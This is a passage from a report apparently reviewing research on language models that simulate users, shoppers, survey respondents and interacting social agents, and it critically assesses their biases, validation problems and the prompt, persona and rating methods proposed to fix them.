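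Some of GPT-4.1's feedback was about things that did not exist, such as complaints about the loading speed of a still picture and praise for guidance from icons that were not there. When a task mentioned planning something with family, it described an ordinary page as "family-friendly". People answered optional questions only when they had something to add, while the model answered every time. Invented complaints can waste a design team's time because somebody has to check each one.

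### Completing tasks too well

A first-click test stops after one choice, so it can't show whether a tester would finish the task. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10 people on 12 tasks in a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. Both the people and the models explained their thinking as they went. The models chose an action from each screenshot and then received the next one.

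People completed 88.2% of the tasks, GPT-4 completed all of them, and Gemini completed 97.2%. The models also took fewer steps and kept closer to the ideal route. The sessions with people revealed 10 places where a user might get stuck, and those with the models revealed 3. People who felt unsure tended to look around several parts of the app and sometimes forgot what they had already seen, while the models did both less.

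The prompt was partly responsible. With the first version, the models wandered almost at random, so the researchers told them to list every plausible next step and rate each one before choosing. Few real users are so methodical. The models also got an automatic hint when they got stuck in a loop. These measures made the simulation work, but they may also have hidden some of the failures it was meant to find.

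In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models to point out likely problems while going through the app, and the models consistently predicted where people had got stuck. They were less successful when they saw the screens separately, without doing the tasks. A model may therefore be able to predict where users will struggle even when it has no trouble there itself, just as the survey models were better at estimating percentages than at playing individuals. Zhong and colleagues had chosen tasks around suspected problems, so the method may do less well on a design where nobody suspects particular problems beforehand.

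*We Ran an Experiment with Synthetic Users* (Rössler, 2026) describes a small test in which five people and five ChatGPT sessions looked for the cheapest plan on the pricing page of Userbrain, a user-testing company that Rössler co-founded. With a basic prompt, ChatGPT worked through the possible combinations and their exact costs, "like a patient accountant". Rössler then told it to scan the page, avoid too much maths and stop at the first answer that seemed good enough.

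Even with the new prompt, all five simulated users solved the first task, while only three of the five people did. On the second task, all five people missed the cheapest option, and three of the simulated users did too, for the same reason. Ten sessions are too few to measure how often the two groups agree, but the test shows that a simulation can reveal one problem and miss another on the same page. Userbrain could tell which problem the simulation had missed only because it had also tested people.

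The consultancy Nielsen Norman Group reported a similar pattern in 2024. It gave ChatGPT a tree test, in which people look for an item in a website's menus without seeing the pages. ChatGPT did far better than most people, according to Growth Designers.

### Time, corrections and side trips

A model's running time does not directly show how long a person would need for a task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tested whether the amount of reasoning text an AI agent (a model that can operate software by itself) generates could be a substitute. For each of 84 tasks in text-based computer interfaces, the researchers compared this amount with the median time of six people. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tasks, was 0.62, with a plausible range from 0.20 to 0.75. The amount of reasoning text can therefore help to show which tasks will take people longest, but not how many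 minutes they will need. The study also found that similar success rates can hide failures on different tasks.

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), agents usually reached the same main goals as human users, some of whom were blind or had low vision, but made fewer corrections and skipped the additional goals that people pursued along the way. If an agent in a usability test buys a train ticket without checking the refund rules, the test won't show that the refund page is confusing.

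### Simulated shoppers on real websites

*UXAgent* (2025), a system from researchers with links to Amazon, creates personas and sends each one to a website as a simulated shopper. A fast process chooses the next click, while a slower one reflects on what has happened. The researchers told 60 agents to buy a jacket in a test shop, and 45 did, after an average of about nine actions.

Five user researchers then examined the recordings and interviewed some of the agents. On average, they rated the data 3 out of 5 for realism and 3.4 for helpfulness. Some found the agents' running commentary too detailed to be realistic, but others liked having so much material for a pilot study. The study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it shows only what these five researchers thought of the data.

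Such data can mislead. Most of the judges noticed that non-binary agents bought less often than the others, and one suggested that the shop had too few unisex jackets. She found an agent that had searched for a unisex jacket, clicked on a women's one and left without buying, and the researchers treated this as proof. But the agent may have looked for unisex clothes only because its persona mentioned its gender. The simulation can't show whether real non-binary shoppers behave this way. In *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026) found a related tension in their own web agent between completing the task and staying true to the persona.

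Agents are more successful at comparing two versions of a page. Companies do this with A/B tests, which show each version to a random group of customers. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar and Perelli (2026) of Amazon built personas from anonymised records of customer behaviour. Their best set-up predicted which version would do better in 75% to 80% of 40 past tests. With so few tests, chance alone could easily move that figure by ten points. The figure may also be too high if the researchers used the same tests to pick the best set-up.

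*SimGym* (2026) reports a similar 77% accuracy for agents running on Gemini 3 Flash that browsed 50 online shops. The correlation between predicted and real changes in how often shoppers added products to their baskets was 0.55. Accuracy fell to 44%, no better than chance, when the researchers gave the agents only a shopping goal and no description of the type of buyer. Detailed personas did not help in the first-click tests, but SimGym's were based on shops' real traffic, which probably predicts buying better than age or personality does.

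As in survey experiments, an error that affects two versions of a design equally cancels out when a company compares them, but it remains when the company tests a single design to see whether people can use it.

### How a perfect tester hides problems

Suppose a confusing button stops one shopper in four. With five human testers, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Simulated testers might get stuck only 2% of the time, because they read all the text, remember it and never lose patience. The chance that at least one of five gets stuck would then be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A hundred simulated testers would probably reveal the problem, but only about two would get stuck, so the team would think the button was a minor problem. If simulated testers never get stuck, adding more of them will not reveal the problem.

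The models' explanations make this worse. When a person says "I think it's under Account, no, wait", the team learns that a label is misleading. A model that gives a tidy reason for every click makes the design look logical, and a team that already believes in its design is likely to agree. More capable models could widen the gap between simulated and real users, because they complete more tasks. The newest model Kuric and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, is older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so their experiment can't show whether this has happened.

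Praise and long lists of problems from simulated users mislead teams about what matters most. In Nielsen Norman Group's comparison, a simulated user said it finished all its online courses and enjoyed the discussion forums. According to Radical Product, which points out that Nielsen Norman Group makes its living from user research, real users often left courses unfinished and avoided the forums, which they found "contrived". A company that believed the simulated user might spend its budget on forums instead of finding out why people drop out.

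Nielsen Norman Group also complained that synthetic users "seem to care about everything". If each of 50 simulated customers mentions the price, the design, the speed and the customer service, all four get 50 mentions, and the counts don't show what to fix first. Ten real customers who mention only the price would be more useful for deciding that.

Models also have trouble judging how serious a problem is. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o review 30 websites three times each against ten well-known usability rules. It was fairly consistent about whether a problem existed but less so about how severe it was, so a team could end up with different priorities after each review.

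### Whether richer feedback is an advantage

Defenders of synthetic feedback argue that a team needs ideas more than measurements early in a project. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers from models and people on three tasks, including word association and sentence completion, and people's answers were among the shortest on all three. The paper suggests that longer answers may be better for generating ideas than for imitating people. This is reasonable only if the extra words add distinct and true observations.

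In the drone survey, model-written answers covered four themes in 31 words, or about eight words per theme, while people used about twelve. The model's extra words therefore added content within each answer, but there was more repetition between answers. GPT-4.1's answers were also long and nearly interchangeable when it played individuals in the first-click study. A team would probably get most of the ideas from the first few answers, and generating hundreds more would make the sample look large but add little else.

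The strongest evidence for the defence comes from reviews in which the model does not pretend to be a user. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, AI reviewers checked two apps against established design rules and found 73% and 77% of the usability issues, while five human experts together found 57% and 63%. Excess knowledge is an advantage here because the reviewer's job is to know the rules. The team can also check many of the findings, such as a button without a label, by looking at the screen.

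An MIT student who used simulated customers to develop a product called MindBuddy found that some of them praised features it did not have, according to MIT Sloan (2025). A simulated survey also suggested strong demand and willingness to pay, which did not match market reports. The student still thought the method sped up the early work, but noticed the invented features only because anyone who knew the product could see that they were missing. Claims about what users want or feel are harder to check because knowing the product is not enough to spot invented ones.

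A fair test of the defence would mix comments from simulated and real users, remove the labels, and have reviewers count the distinct problems in each set. The researchers would then watch a new group of people use the product and record which of those problems occurred. This would show how many useful observations each source provides per hundred comments, and how many false ones the team would have to discard.

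## Simulations in which many agents interact

When simulated people talk to each other, what one says becomes part of the next one's prompt. A tendency that would otherwise spoil only one interview or test session can then spread through the group and grow. Researchers build such groups to study how opinions, rumours and new products spread. They took the idea from an older method that used hardly any words.

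### Simple rules and many agents

An agent-based model is a program containing many simulated individuals, called agents, and a few rules for how they react to each other. The researcher runs it to see what pattern appears in the whole group. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare this to a flock of starlings, in which each bird responds to its neighbours and none leads. A program that copies only these responses reproduces the movement of the whole flock. In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling used the method to show how people's preferences about their neighbours could produce segregated districts.

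The Bass model of 1969 describes how a product such as colour television spreads. In the agent-based version, each agent without the product may buy it each year for two reasons. Advertising persuades it with probability p, and its neighbours persuade it with probability q times the share of them who already own one. For the whole population, the equation is

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

where F(t) is the share of people who already own the product and f(t) is the share who buy it that year. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.15, 1% of people buy it in the first year, and 4.25% buy it in the year when half already own it. Sales start slowly, speed up and then tail off as buyers run out. The model leaves out almost everything about people, but a researcher can change q and see exactly what imitation does to the curve.

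With a language model, each agent instead gets a persona, a memory and the ability to talk.

### A town of 25 agents

The best-known early case is the town of Smallville, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. Each of its 25 characters started with a one-paragraph description, and the model behind ChatGPT wrote what they did and said. The program kept a written record of each character's experiences and put the relevant ones back into the prompt, along with conclusions and plans the model had based on them.

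The researchers interviewed the characters with questions such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of a character's life and ranked five answers to the same question by how believable they were. The full system and three reduced versions of it each produced one answer, and a paid worker wrote the fifth in the character's voice. On a rating scale similar to the one used for chess players, the full system scored 29.89, the workers 22.95 and the version without any memory 21.21.

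Believability is a weak test of realism because the characters are fictional, so there are no real people's answers to compare with theirs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' answers were also a modest standard. A fluent and detailed answer could rank first even if real people rarely talk that way.

The researchers then let the town run for two simulated days. They had given one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, and 5 of the 12 she had invited came. The share of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%.

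The paper describes several of the faults this report has met elsewhere:

- Excess detail appeared when Isabella, who knew that a neighbour was standing for mayor, added that he would make an announcement the next day. Nobody had told her so.
- Excess knowledge appeared when a character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which an economist of the same name wrote in the 18th century.
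- Idealisation appeared in a marriage. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended with "It was good talking to you as always".

Isabella also rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, which didn't suit her character. Over time, she took on other characters' interests and began to say that she was very interested in literature. The researchers suspected that assistant tuning had made her so agreeable. Her character changed because she kept agreeing with others, which could not have happened in a single interview.

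### One writer or two

Two models can each play one person in a simulated conversation, or one model can write both parts. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. The characters had private goals. In one scene, a seller wants $100 for an antique chair and the buyer hopes to get it for $80. In "script" mode, one model received both characters' goals and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, each character had its own model, which received only that character's goal and secrets.

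| | Script | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining conversations that end in a sale | 94% | 30% |
| Point at which the name of a mutual friend first comes up (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The second row comes from a task in which two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single writer knew the answer and had a character mention the right name almost at once. Checking either character's facts would not detect this excess knowledge, because the character seems only to have made a lucky guess.

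Human judges found the scripts more natural, even though the characters in them knew things they couldn't have known. This was partly because the separate agents wrote overly long messages, and asking them to be brief did not easily fix the problem. After further training on 1,252 scripts, GPT-3.5 in agents mode sounded as natural as the scripts and closed a sale in 93% of cases. But it had learned to agree rather than bargain, and it barely improved at tasks that required the characters to share information. Neither the 94% nor the 30% sale rate comes from real buyers and sellers, so the experiment shows how much the method matters but not which method is more realistic.

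Zhou and colleagues also looked at the program behind Smallville and found that its first version used script mode for conversations, which the paper on Smallville had not reported. Script mode may partly explain why the characters got along so easily.

### Why realistic agents may make a worse model

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue in *Too Human to Model* that the method would often fail even if better language models removed these faults, because a model exists to simplify. They support this with a thought experiment in which they try to rebuild the Bass model with 100 talking agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, who distrusts it.

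The first problem is that one step of the Bass model covers a year, while a conversation takes minutes. Either one chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of changing attitudes, or the program has to generate a year of chats, which costs money even though most of them are trivial.

Suppose the modeller chooses to simulate one chat a year. Real acquaintances would spend much of it on the weather and gossip, which gives the modeller no information about sales. The prompt therefore has to keep the agents on the subject and make them decide within, say, ten exchanges. This removes most of the spontaneous talk that was the reason for using a language model.

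The agents also need some basis for deciding. If the prompt tells them to count how many friends own the product and to check the price, the conversation is unnecessary and the modeller has returned to a simple rule. If the agents are to decide based on past conversations, the modeller must give them a memory and instruct them to use it, so the prompt again shapes the result.

Stony's scepticism causes a further problem. He should not buy the product just because Novy falsely reminds him that he has already seen it work. But a real sceptic might change his mind over twenty years, so a Stony who can never be persuaded is also unrealistic. The modeller has to decide how firmly the prompt should hold him to his character, and there is no obvious way to know what is right.

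Finally, the program produces a sales curve and a huge amount of dialogue. If the curve rises too fast, the modeller can only reword prompts and try again, without knowing which words made the difference, whereas a user of the Bass model can lower q. The dialogue contains thousands of plausible reasons for buying but doesn't show which of them produced the curve.

Zeng and colleagues call the result an "uncanny valley", in which the agents are too detailed to explain anything and too artificial to count as evidence about people. On this view, too much detail does harm even when every detail is realistic. They still think talking agents suit training, role play and the study of how people argue, where the wording matters and a conversation takes as long as it would in real life.

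### Replies to the argument

Simple models also have a poor record. Larooij and Törnberg write that modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, with little evidence that people follow them. Other researchers could almost never reproduce the published results, and some turned out to be caused by software bugs. Schelling's model is easy to understand, but critics object that it leaves out racism in institutions and lending.

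*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues instead that theoretical arguments are limited and that rigorous testing has to settle the matter. This is a good answer to anyone who says that talking agents can never predict what groups do. It is a weaker answer to Zeng and colleagues, whose main complaint is that a simulation could produce the right curve without explaining it.

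The claim that modellers have nothing to adjust is too strong, however. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, connected 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had them discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. They varied who heard whom and how much weight the prompts told agents to give their own opinion. An older mathematical theory, the DeGroot model, assumes that people repeatedly average the opinions they hear, and predicts that disagreement will halve every

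ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, by absolute size, of the table showing how much each agent listens to each other one. It is close to 1 when opinions take a long time to get round the network. At 0.9, disagreement should halve in about 6.6 rounds, and at 0.5 in one. The measured times closely matched the formula, so the researchers did have something they could change with a predictable effect.

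But the theory failed to predict the agents' final opinions. It predicts that the final opinion will be an average of the starting ones, with more weight for more influential agents. Its predictions of whether agents would finish for, against or neutral were right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while discussions of veganism drifted towards approval. The agents' starting opinions mattered less than the leanings of the model that simulated them all.

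### How a small bias grows

For example, suppose half of a very large group supports a new bus lane. In each round, every agent reads three messages from randomly chosen agents and takes the side that most of them support. If a share x of the group supports the lane, the chance that at least two of the three messages do is 3x² − 2x³. This is one half when x is one half, so without any bias the group would stay evenly split.

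Suppose the model is slightly too agreeable, so that in each round 2% of the agents who would have opposed the lane support it instead.

| Round | Support when agents read each other | Support when each agent is alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 55% | 53% |
| 5 | 62% | 55% |
| 7 | 77% | 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 59% |

The bias moves opinion by only one point in the first round. Each small majority then produces more messages in favour, which produce a larger majority. If every agent copied one random message instead of siding with the majority of three, support would reach only 59%, the same as without any conversation. The outcome depends heavily on the rule by which agents respond to each other, which nobody has specified for language models.

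*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment with a similar comparison. Its 25 agents had jobs such as nurse or shop owner and discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of politics for ten rounds. Twelve agents started on each side and one was neutral. The researchers ran each group twice, once with the agents reading each other's messages and once with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages. Another model rated every message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for).

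| After ten rounds | Variance of opinions | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Each agent alone | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Agents read a few others, mostly near them | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Agents read others, mostly in their half of the group | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Agents read everyone | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Even when alone, the agents lost much of their variety, nearly all of it in the second round, so part of the loss comes from the model rather than the discussion. But in 98 of 108 comparisons, the groups ended up with less variety than the same agents alone. The groups also ended further from neutral than they began, rather than settling on a compromise, and in 53 of them every agent that still had an opinion was on the same side. Three sets of prompts designed to protect minority views mostly delayed the loss by about a round.

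The experiment had no human groups, so it can't show how much variety real nurses and shopkeepers would lose in ten rounds. It used small open models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Groups running on Llama or Mistral sometimes became unanimous, but those running on Qwen never did. Models also differed in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025), where most GPT-4o agents ended up supportive, but some agents running on models trained to reason at length stayed strongly opposed.

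Testing agents one at a time does not reliably show which way a group will lean. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes groups of 24 agents that had to agree on one of two words. Interaction could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or lead the group to the word that single agents chose less often. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), researchers changed the probability of one answer directly and traced the effect on the group's choice. Chance mattered less as the group grew, so a larger simulation makes a biased result look more dependable.

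Some group behaviour also occurs only when people differ. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) gives the example of Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose three friends are choosing between a café, a pub and a park. One ranks them café, pub, park, another pub, park, café, and the third park, café, pub. Two of the three prefer the café to the pub, two prefer the pub to the park, and two prefer the park to the café, so whichever place they choose, a majority would prefer another. If a model gives all three friends the most typical ranking, they agree at once and the paradox doesn't occur.

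### Comparing groups of agents with groups of people

Few of these experiments include people. Larooij and Törnberg cite one that does, on the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes of a post influence how later readers react. On a simulated version of Reddit, the effect was stronger among agents than among people.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) mixed people and language models in a game where groups had to describe things together. Language models made up 0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% of the players. The similarity in meaning between players' final descriptions averaged 0.695 in groups made up only of people, and was 8.0% higher when one player in eight was a language model. When there were few agents, they adapted to the people's way of describing things, but when there were many, the people moved towards the agents' wording, although the level of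 agreement was similar. Measuring only how much a group agrees would therefore not show whose view it has adopted.

Most simulations of social groups have not had even this kind of check. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 that they found in a March 2025 search. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the result looked believable, and some researchers asked a language model to make these judgements. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence. One person classified all the studies, so another reader might count a few differently.

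Fourteen of the 35 used agreement with a well-known social pattern as a main test. This can make a simulation look better than it is, because the model's training text probably describes echo chambers and conformity, and the model may simply reproduce them. Agents that agree too readily would also pass a test for conformity, so a fault in the simulation would be counted as evidence that it works.

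Larooij and Törnberg recommend using human data and several runs to test the particular process that a simulation is meant to explain. For example, researchers studying how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network should check whether agents share posts and form connections as people do, since human-sounding posts are little evidence of that.

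## Trials of better prompts, personas and question formats

Most companies and researchers who simulate people rent a model and cannot retrain it, but they can change the instructions, the persona and the form of the answer, usually at little cost. Changes to the instructions mainly aim to reduce excess detail and idealisation. Richer personas are meant to make each respondent more individual, and new answer formats and added randomness aim to reduce variance compression.

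### Instructions to be brief, vague or impatient

After comparing real and simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the simulated customer and GPT-5.2 as the chatbot.

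| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that hedge | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that show frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and early disclosure moved about halfway towards the human level. But hedging, which had been close to the human level, almost doubled, and frustration became rarer despite an instruction in the prompt to express it.

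Two parts of the index account for roughly the whole fall. The score for reaction to errors dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, partly because a small change in a rare habit can move the score a lot. Frustration had matched the human rate exactly, for a score of 100, and a change of 0.6 percentage points cut that to 70. The other part is stronger evidence that the simulation got worse, because the average gap between the chatbot's success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 to 29 points. Zhou and colleagues call the trial small and do not conclude that prompting can never work.

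A likely difficulty is that an instruction names a habit but not its frequency. Real customers hedged in about one message in seventeen. The model writes each conversation without seeing the others, so it cannot make only a few customers hesitant. A developer could set the share in advance, for example by giving one customer in ten an impatient persona, but would need human conversations to know whether that share is right.

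### More facts in the persona

Verasight tested richer personas in several rounds. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) describe the second in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*. They began with the best set-up from the first test and 1,500 personas based on real participants. They told the model to reason step by step and added official records of whether each person had voted in 2024. They also tried GPT-5, and then GPT-5 with each person's opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs.

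The questions covered Trump's performance, voting intention for Congress and immigration, and a different set-up was most accurate on each. The set-up that came within a point of the real result on voting intention did worst on approval of Trump. GPT-5 with all the extra facts was still 11.3 points off on immigration. A pollster with no human answers to check against could not have known which set-up to use.

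*Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) found that synthetic samples failed on both political and non-political questions. Verasight reports that GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option on 52 questions about subjects such as health care and education.

In June 2026, Verasight tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. It drew 1,000 real people's age, sex, income and location from census data. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier interviews then predicted each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source. GPT-5.4 read each profile and estimated how likely that person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions.

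The average error was 6.6 points. On approval of Trump and voting intention it was only about 2 points, close to the chance error of a real poll of 1,000 people. On how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela, it was 12.8. Verasight also reports what each ingredient did:

- **Step-by-step reasoning** about the persona cut the average error from 8.0 to 6.7 points, the largest gain.
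- **A larger model** did about as well as a smaller version of it, and combining GPT with Claude left the error unchanged.
- **Current news** in the prompt made most answers worse. The simulated people treated the national picture in the briefing as an instruction and all moved towards it.
- **More simulated people** hardly helped. Going from 500 to 5,000 cut the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The errors within parties were larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Most simulations exaggerate the differences between parties, but this one pulled both towards an even split. The personas may be the cause, because separate statistical models supplied their party, ideology and past vote, which could have produced Democrats with a Republican's voting record.

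To make up for missing "don't know" answers, the prompt also told the model how common they should be, such as 2–5% on approval of the president and 18–35% on obscure policies. This can make the totals look more human, but the researchers supplied the numbers and would have to guess them on a subject that nobody has polled.

Prolific, which supplied participants for several studies of simulated users, tested increasingly detailed personas in August 2026. Its researchers surveyed 996 Americans on politics and consumer subjects, and an AI interviewer questioned them at length. The researchers then simulated the answers with no persona, with demographic facts, and with those facts plus the person's interview transcript. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic facts roughly tripled the error,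 compared with asking the model once for the overall percentages. Adding the transcripts halved the loss of variety in the answers, but the simulations were still no more accurate than asking once for the percentages.

The method that was worst at reproducing the spread of answers was among the best at identifying the most popular one. A company that checks only whether its synthetic sample got the most popular answer right could therefore choose that method. Prolific has a commercial interest in human participants, but its finding about personas agrees with results from researchers who have no such interest.

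### Where the facts in a persona come from

Some teams build personas from records of people's behaviour, such as their online activity. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested eight sources of such records with three models and five survey datasets. The personas worked much better when the researchers knew people's true demographics. When a model had to infer these from the behaviour, its mistakes put personas in the wrong groups and made the simulation less accurate.

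Other teams ask a model to write the personas. In large experiments on US election forecasts and opinion surveys, ad hoc methods of generating personas caused significant errors. One reason may be that stereotypes affect both the persona and its answers. A model that invents Denise's hobbies and worries draws on its stereotype of a school-bus driver, and the same stereotype then shapes her answers.

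Matching the personas to official statistics does not solve this. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) found that the demographic shares in a set of synthetic personas were within 1.81 percentage points of the official ones, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. But even an exact match on sex, age and province would not guarantee that a model's answers vary with those traits as real people's answers do. For example, a sample can contain the right number of bus drivers while the model gives all of them the same opinion.

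### From free text to a rating

Language models asked to rate something from 1 to 5 often give the safe middle answer, 3. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, attributed this to the question format and proposed semantic similarity rating. They work at the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. They used data from 57 surveys, each about one idea for a personal-care product, with 9,300 American participants in total. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash simulated the consumers.

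The method has five steps:

1. The model receives a persona and a picture of the product idea, and writes a brief reply to the question of how likely it is to buy the product.
2. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts the reply.
3. The same program converts five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from very unlikely to very likely to buy.
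4. A calculation compares the reply with each statement using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then divides each result by their sum. The results serve as the probabilities of the five ratings.
5. The researchers average these probabilities over six sets of reference statements, and then over all the simulated consumers.

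Suppose the five similarities are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.46. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52. The reply therefore counts as 8% of a 2, 19% of a 3, 42% of a 4 and 31% of a 5.

The table compares this method with two others for GPT-4o. Similarity of spread is 1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, so a score of 1 means the model's ratings had the same distribution as people's.

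| Method | Similarity of spread | Product ranking, relative to people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Model writes a reply, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Semantic similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

Maier and colleagues describe the last figure as 90% of human test–retest reliability. To calculate it, they randomly split each survey's participants into two halves and averaged each product's ratings within each half. The correlation between the halves across the 57 products shows how consistently people rank them. They then divided the correlation between the simulated consumers and one of the halves by the correlation between the two halves.

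The 90% figure is a ratio of two correlations, not a correlation of 0.90, and it concerns only the averages for products. If the two halves of real people had a correlation of 0.7, the simulated consumers' correlation would be 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation between products. The figure doesn't show that 90% of answers were right, or that the method can predict what one person will buy.

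Scores can also exceed 100%, because the results from both halves of the real people contain chance error and a perfect prediction of each product's appeal would contain none. If the halves have a correlation of 0.7, the perfect prediction would have a correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84, with either of them, and would score about 120%. So 90% is a good result, but it is further from a perfect prediction than it sounds.

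Much of the realistic spread can come from the conversion rather than from differences of opinion. If 200 simulated consumers all wrote the reply in the example above, the survey would still show a mixture of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In one trial, Maier and colleagues removed the personas entirely. Gemini's ratings matched the spread of people's ratings better, with a similarity of 0.91, but its score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%. A realistic spread therefore did not show that the simulated consumers could tell good products from bad ones.

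The ranking result is more impressive. Semantic similarity rating scored 88% without any training on the surveys, while a conventional prediction program trained on real answers from half the surveys scored 65% on the other half. The simulated consumers evidently used information in the product ideas, probably because the models' training text often discusses such products. Maier and colleagues warn that the method may not work for products the training text rarely discusses.

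They also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method could do worse on others. On a second question, about the product's relevance, the ranking score was 82% with semantic similarity rating and 91% when the model rated its own replies. Semantic similarity rating also does not reduce excess detail. The simulated consumers' replies were still far richer than people's comments, and Maier and colleagues count this as an advantage.

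Later tests had mixed results. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) applied the method to 69 test statements from eight domains. It gave exactly the right rating for 65–77% of them, compared with 87% when Claude did the rating and 83% when GPT-4o did. Reference statements in everyday language did 29 percentage points better than formal ones, so a small change in wording can matter more than the choice of method. The paper favours semantic similarity rating because the method's ratings had a variance of 0.87, about four times that of the models' ratings. But the variance in the example with one opinion is 0.8, so a wide spread alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

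*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten open models, using four datasets on political attitudes from two countries. The models predicted people's answers significantly better when they had to choose from the listed options than when they wrote freely and their text was sorted afterwards. Free text may work better for opinions on a new toothpaste than for political questions, where the listed options already cover most of what people want to say.

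### Asking for probabilities

Researchers can also ask a model how likely each answer is instead of asking it to choose one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows why this helps. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts. On 100 Pew questions, the total variation distance between its answers and people's was 0.46 when it played 100 personas, and 0.22 when it described the whole population's answers in one reply.

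The cross-domain benchmark and the Prolific study found similar gains when models gave probabilities for each persona, and the Prolific study reported 35–48% less error. It also tried reweighting the simulated groups to match the population, a standard correction for surveys, but this did not remove the remaining error. No method was as accurate as a second sample of people.

The benefit of asking for probabilities is clearest for questions where people tick every option that applies. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave five models panels of up to 500 personas. In two of the models' panels, no persona reported visiting an emergency room in the past year, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. In the main comparisons, 66 of the 128 options received no ticks from any persona. When the same personas instead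 gave a probability for each option, none of the 128 was empty, and the error on questions with no limit on the number of ticks fell by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points.

This does not make the simulated people more varied. If every persona reports a 20% chance of an emergency visit, the total is about right, but no simulated person describes one. Doudkin, whose company Minds AI Labs works on synthetic panels, found that on a German question allowing at most two choices, two models' probabilities added up to more than six choices per person, and the error grew until he scaled them down. When he asked each model directly for the population's percentages, without any personas, the average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for panels that ticked options. Matching published totals is therefore no evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

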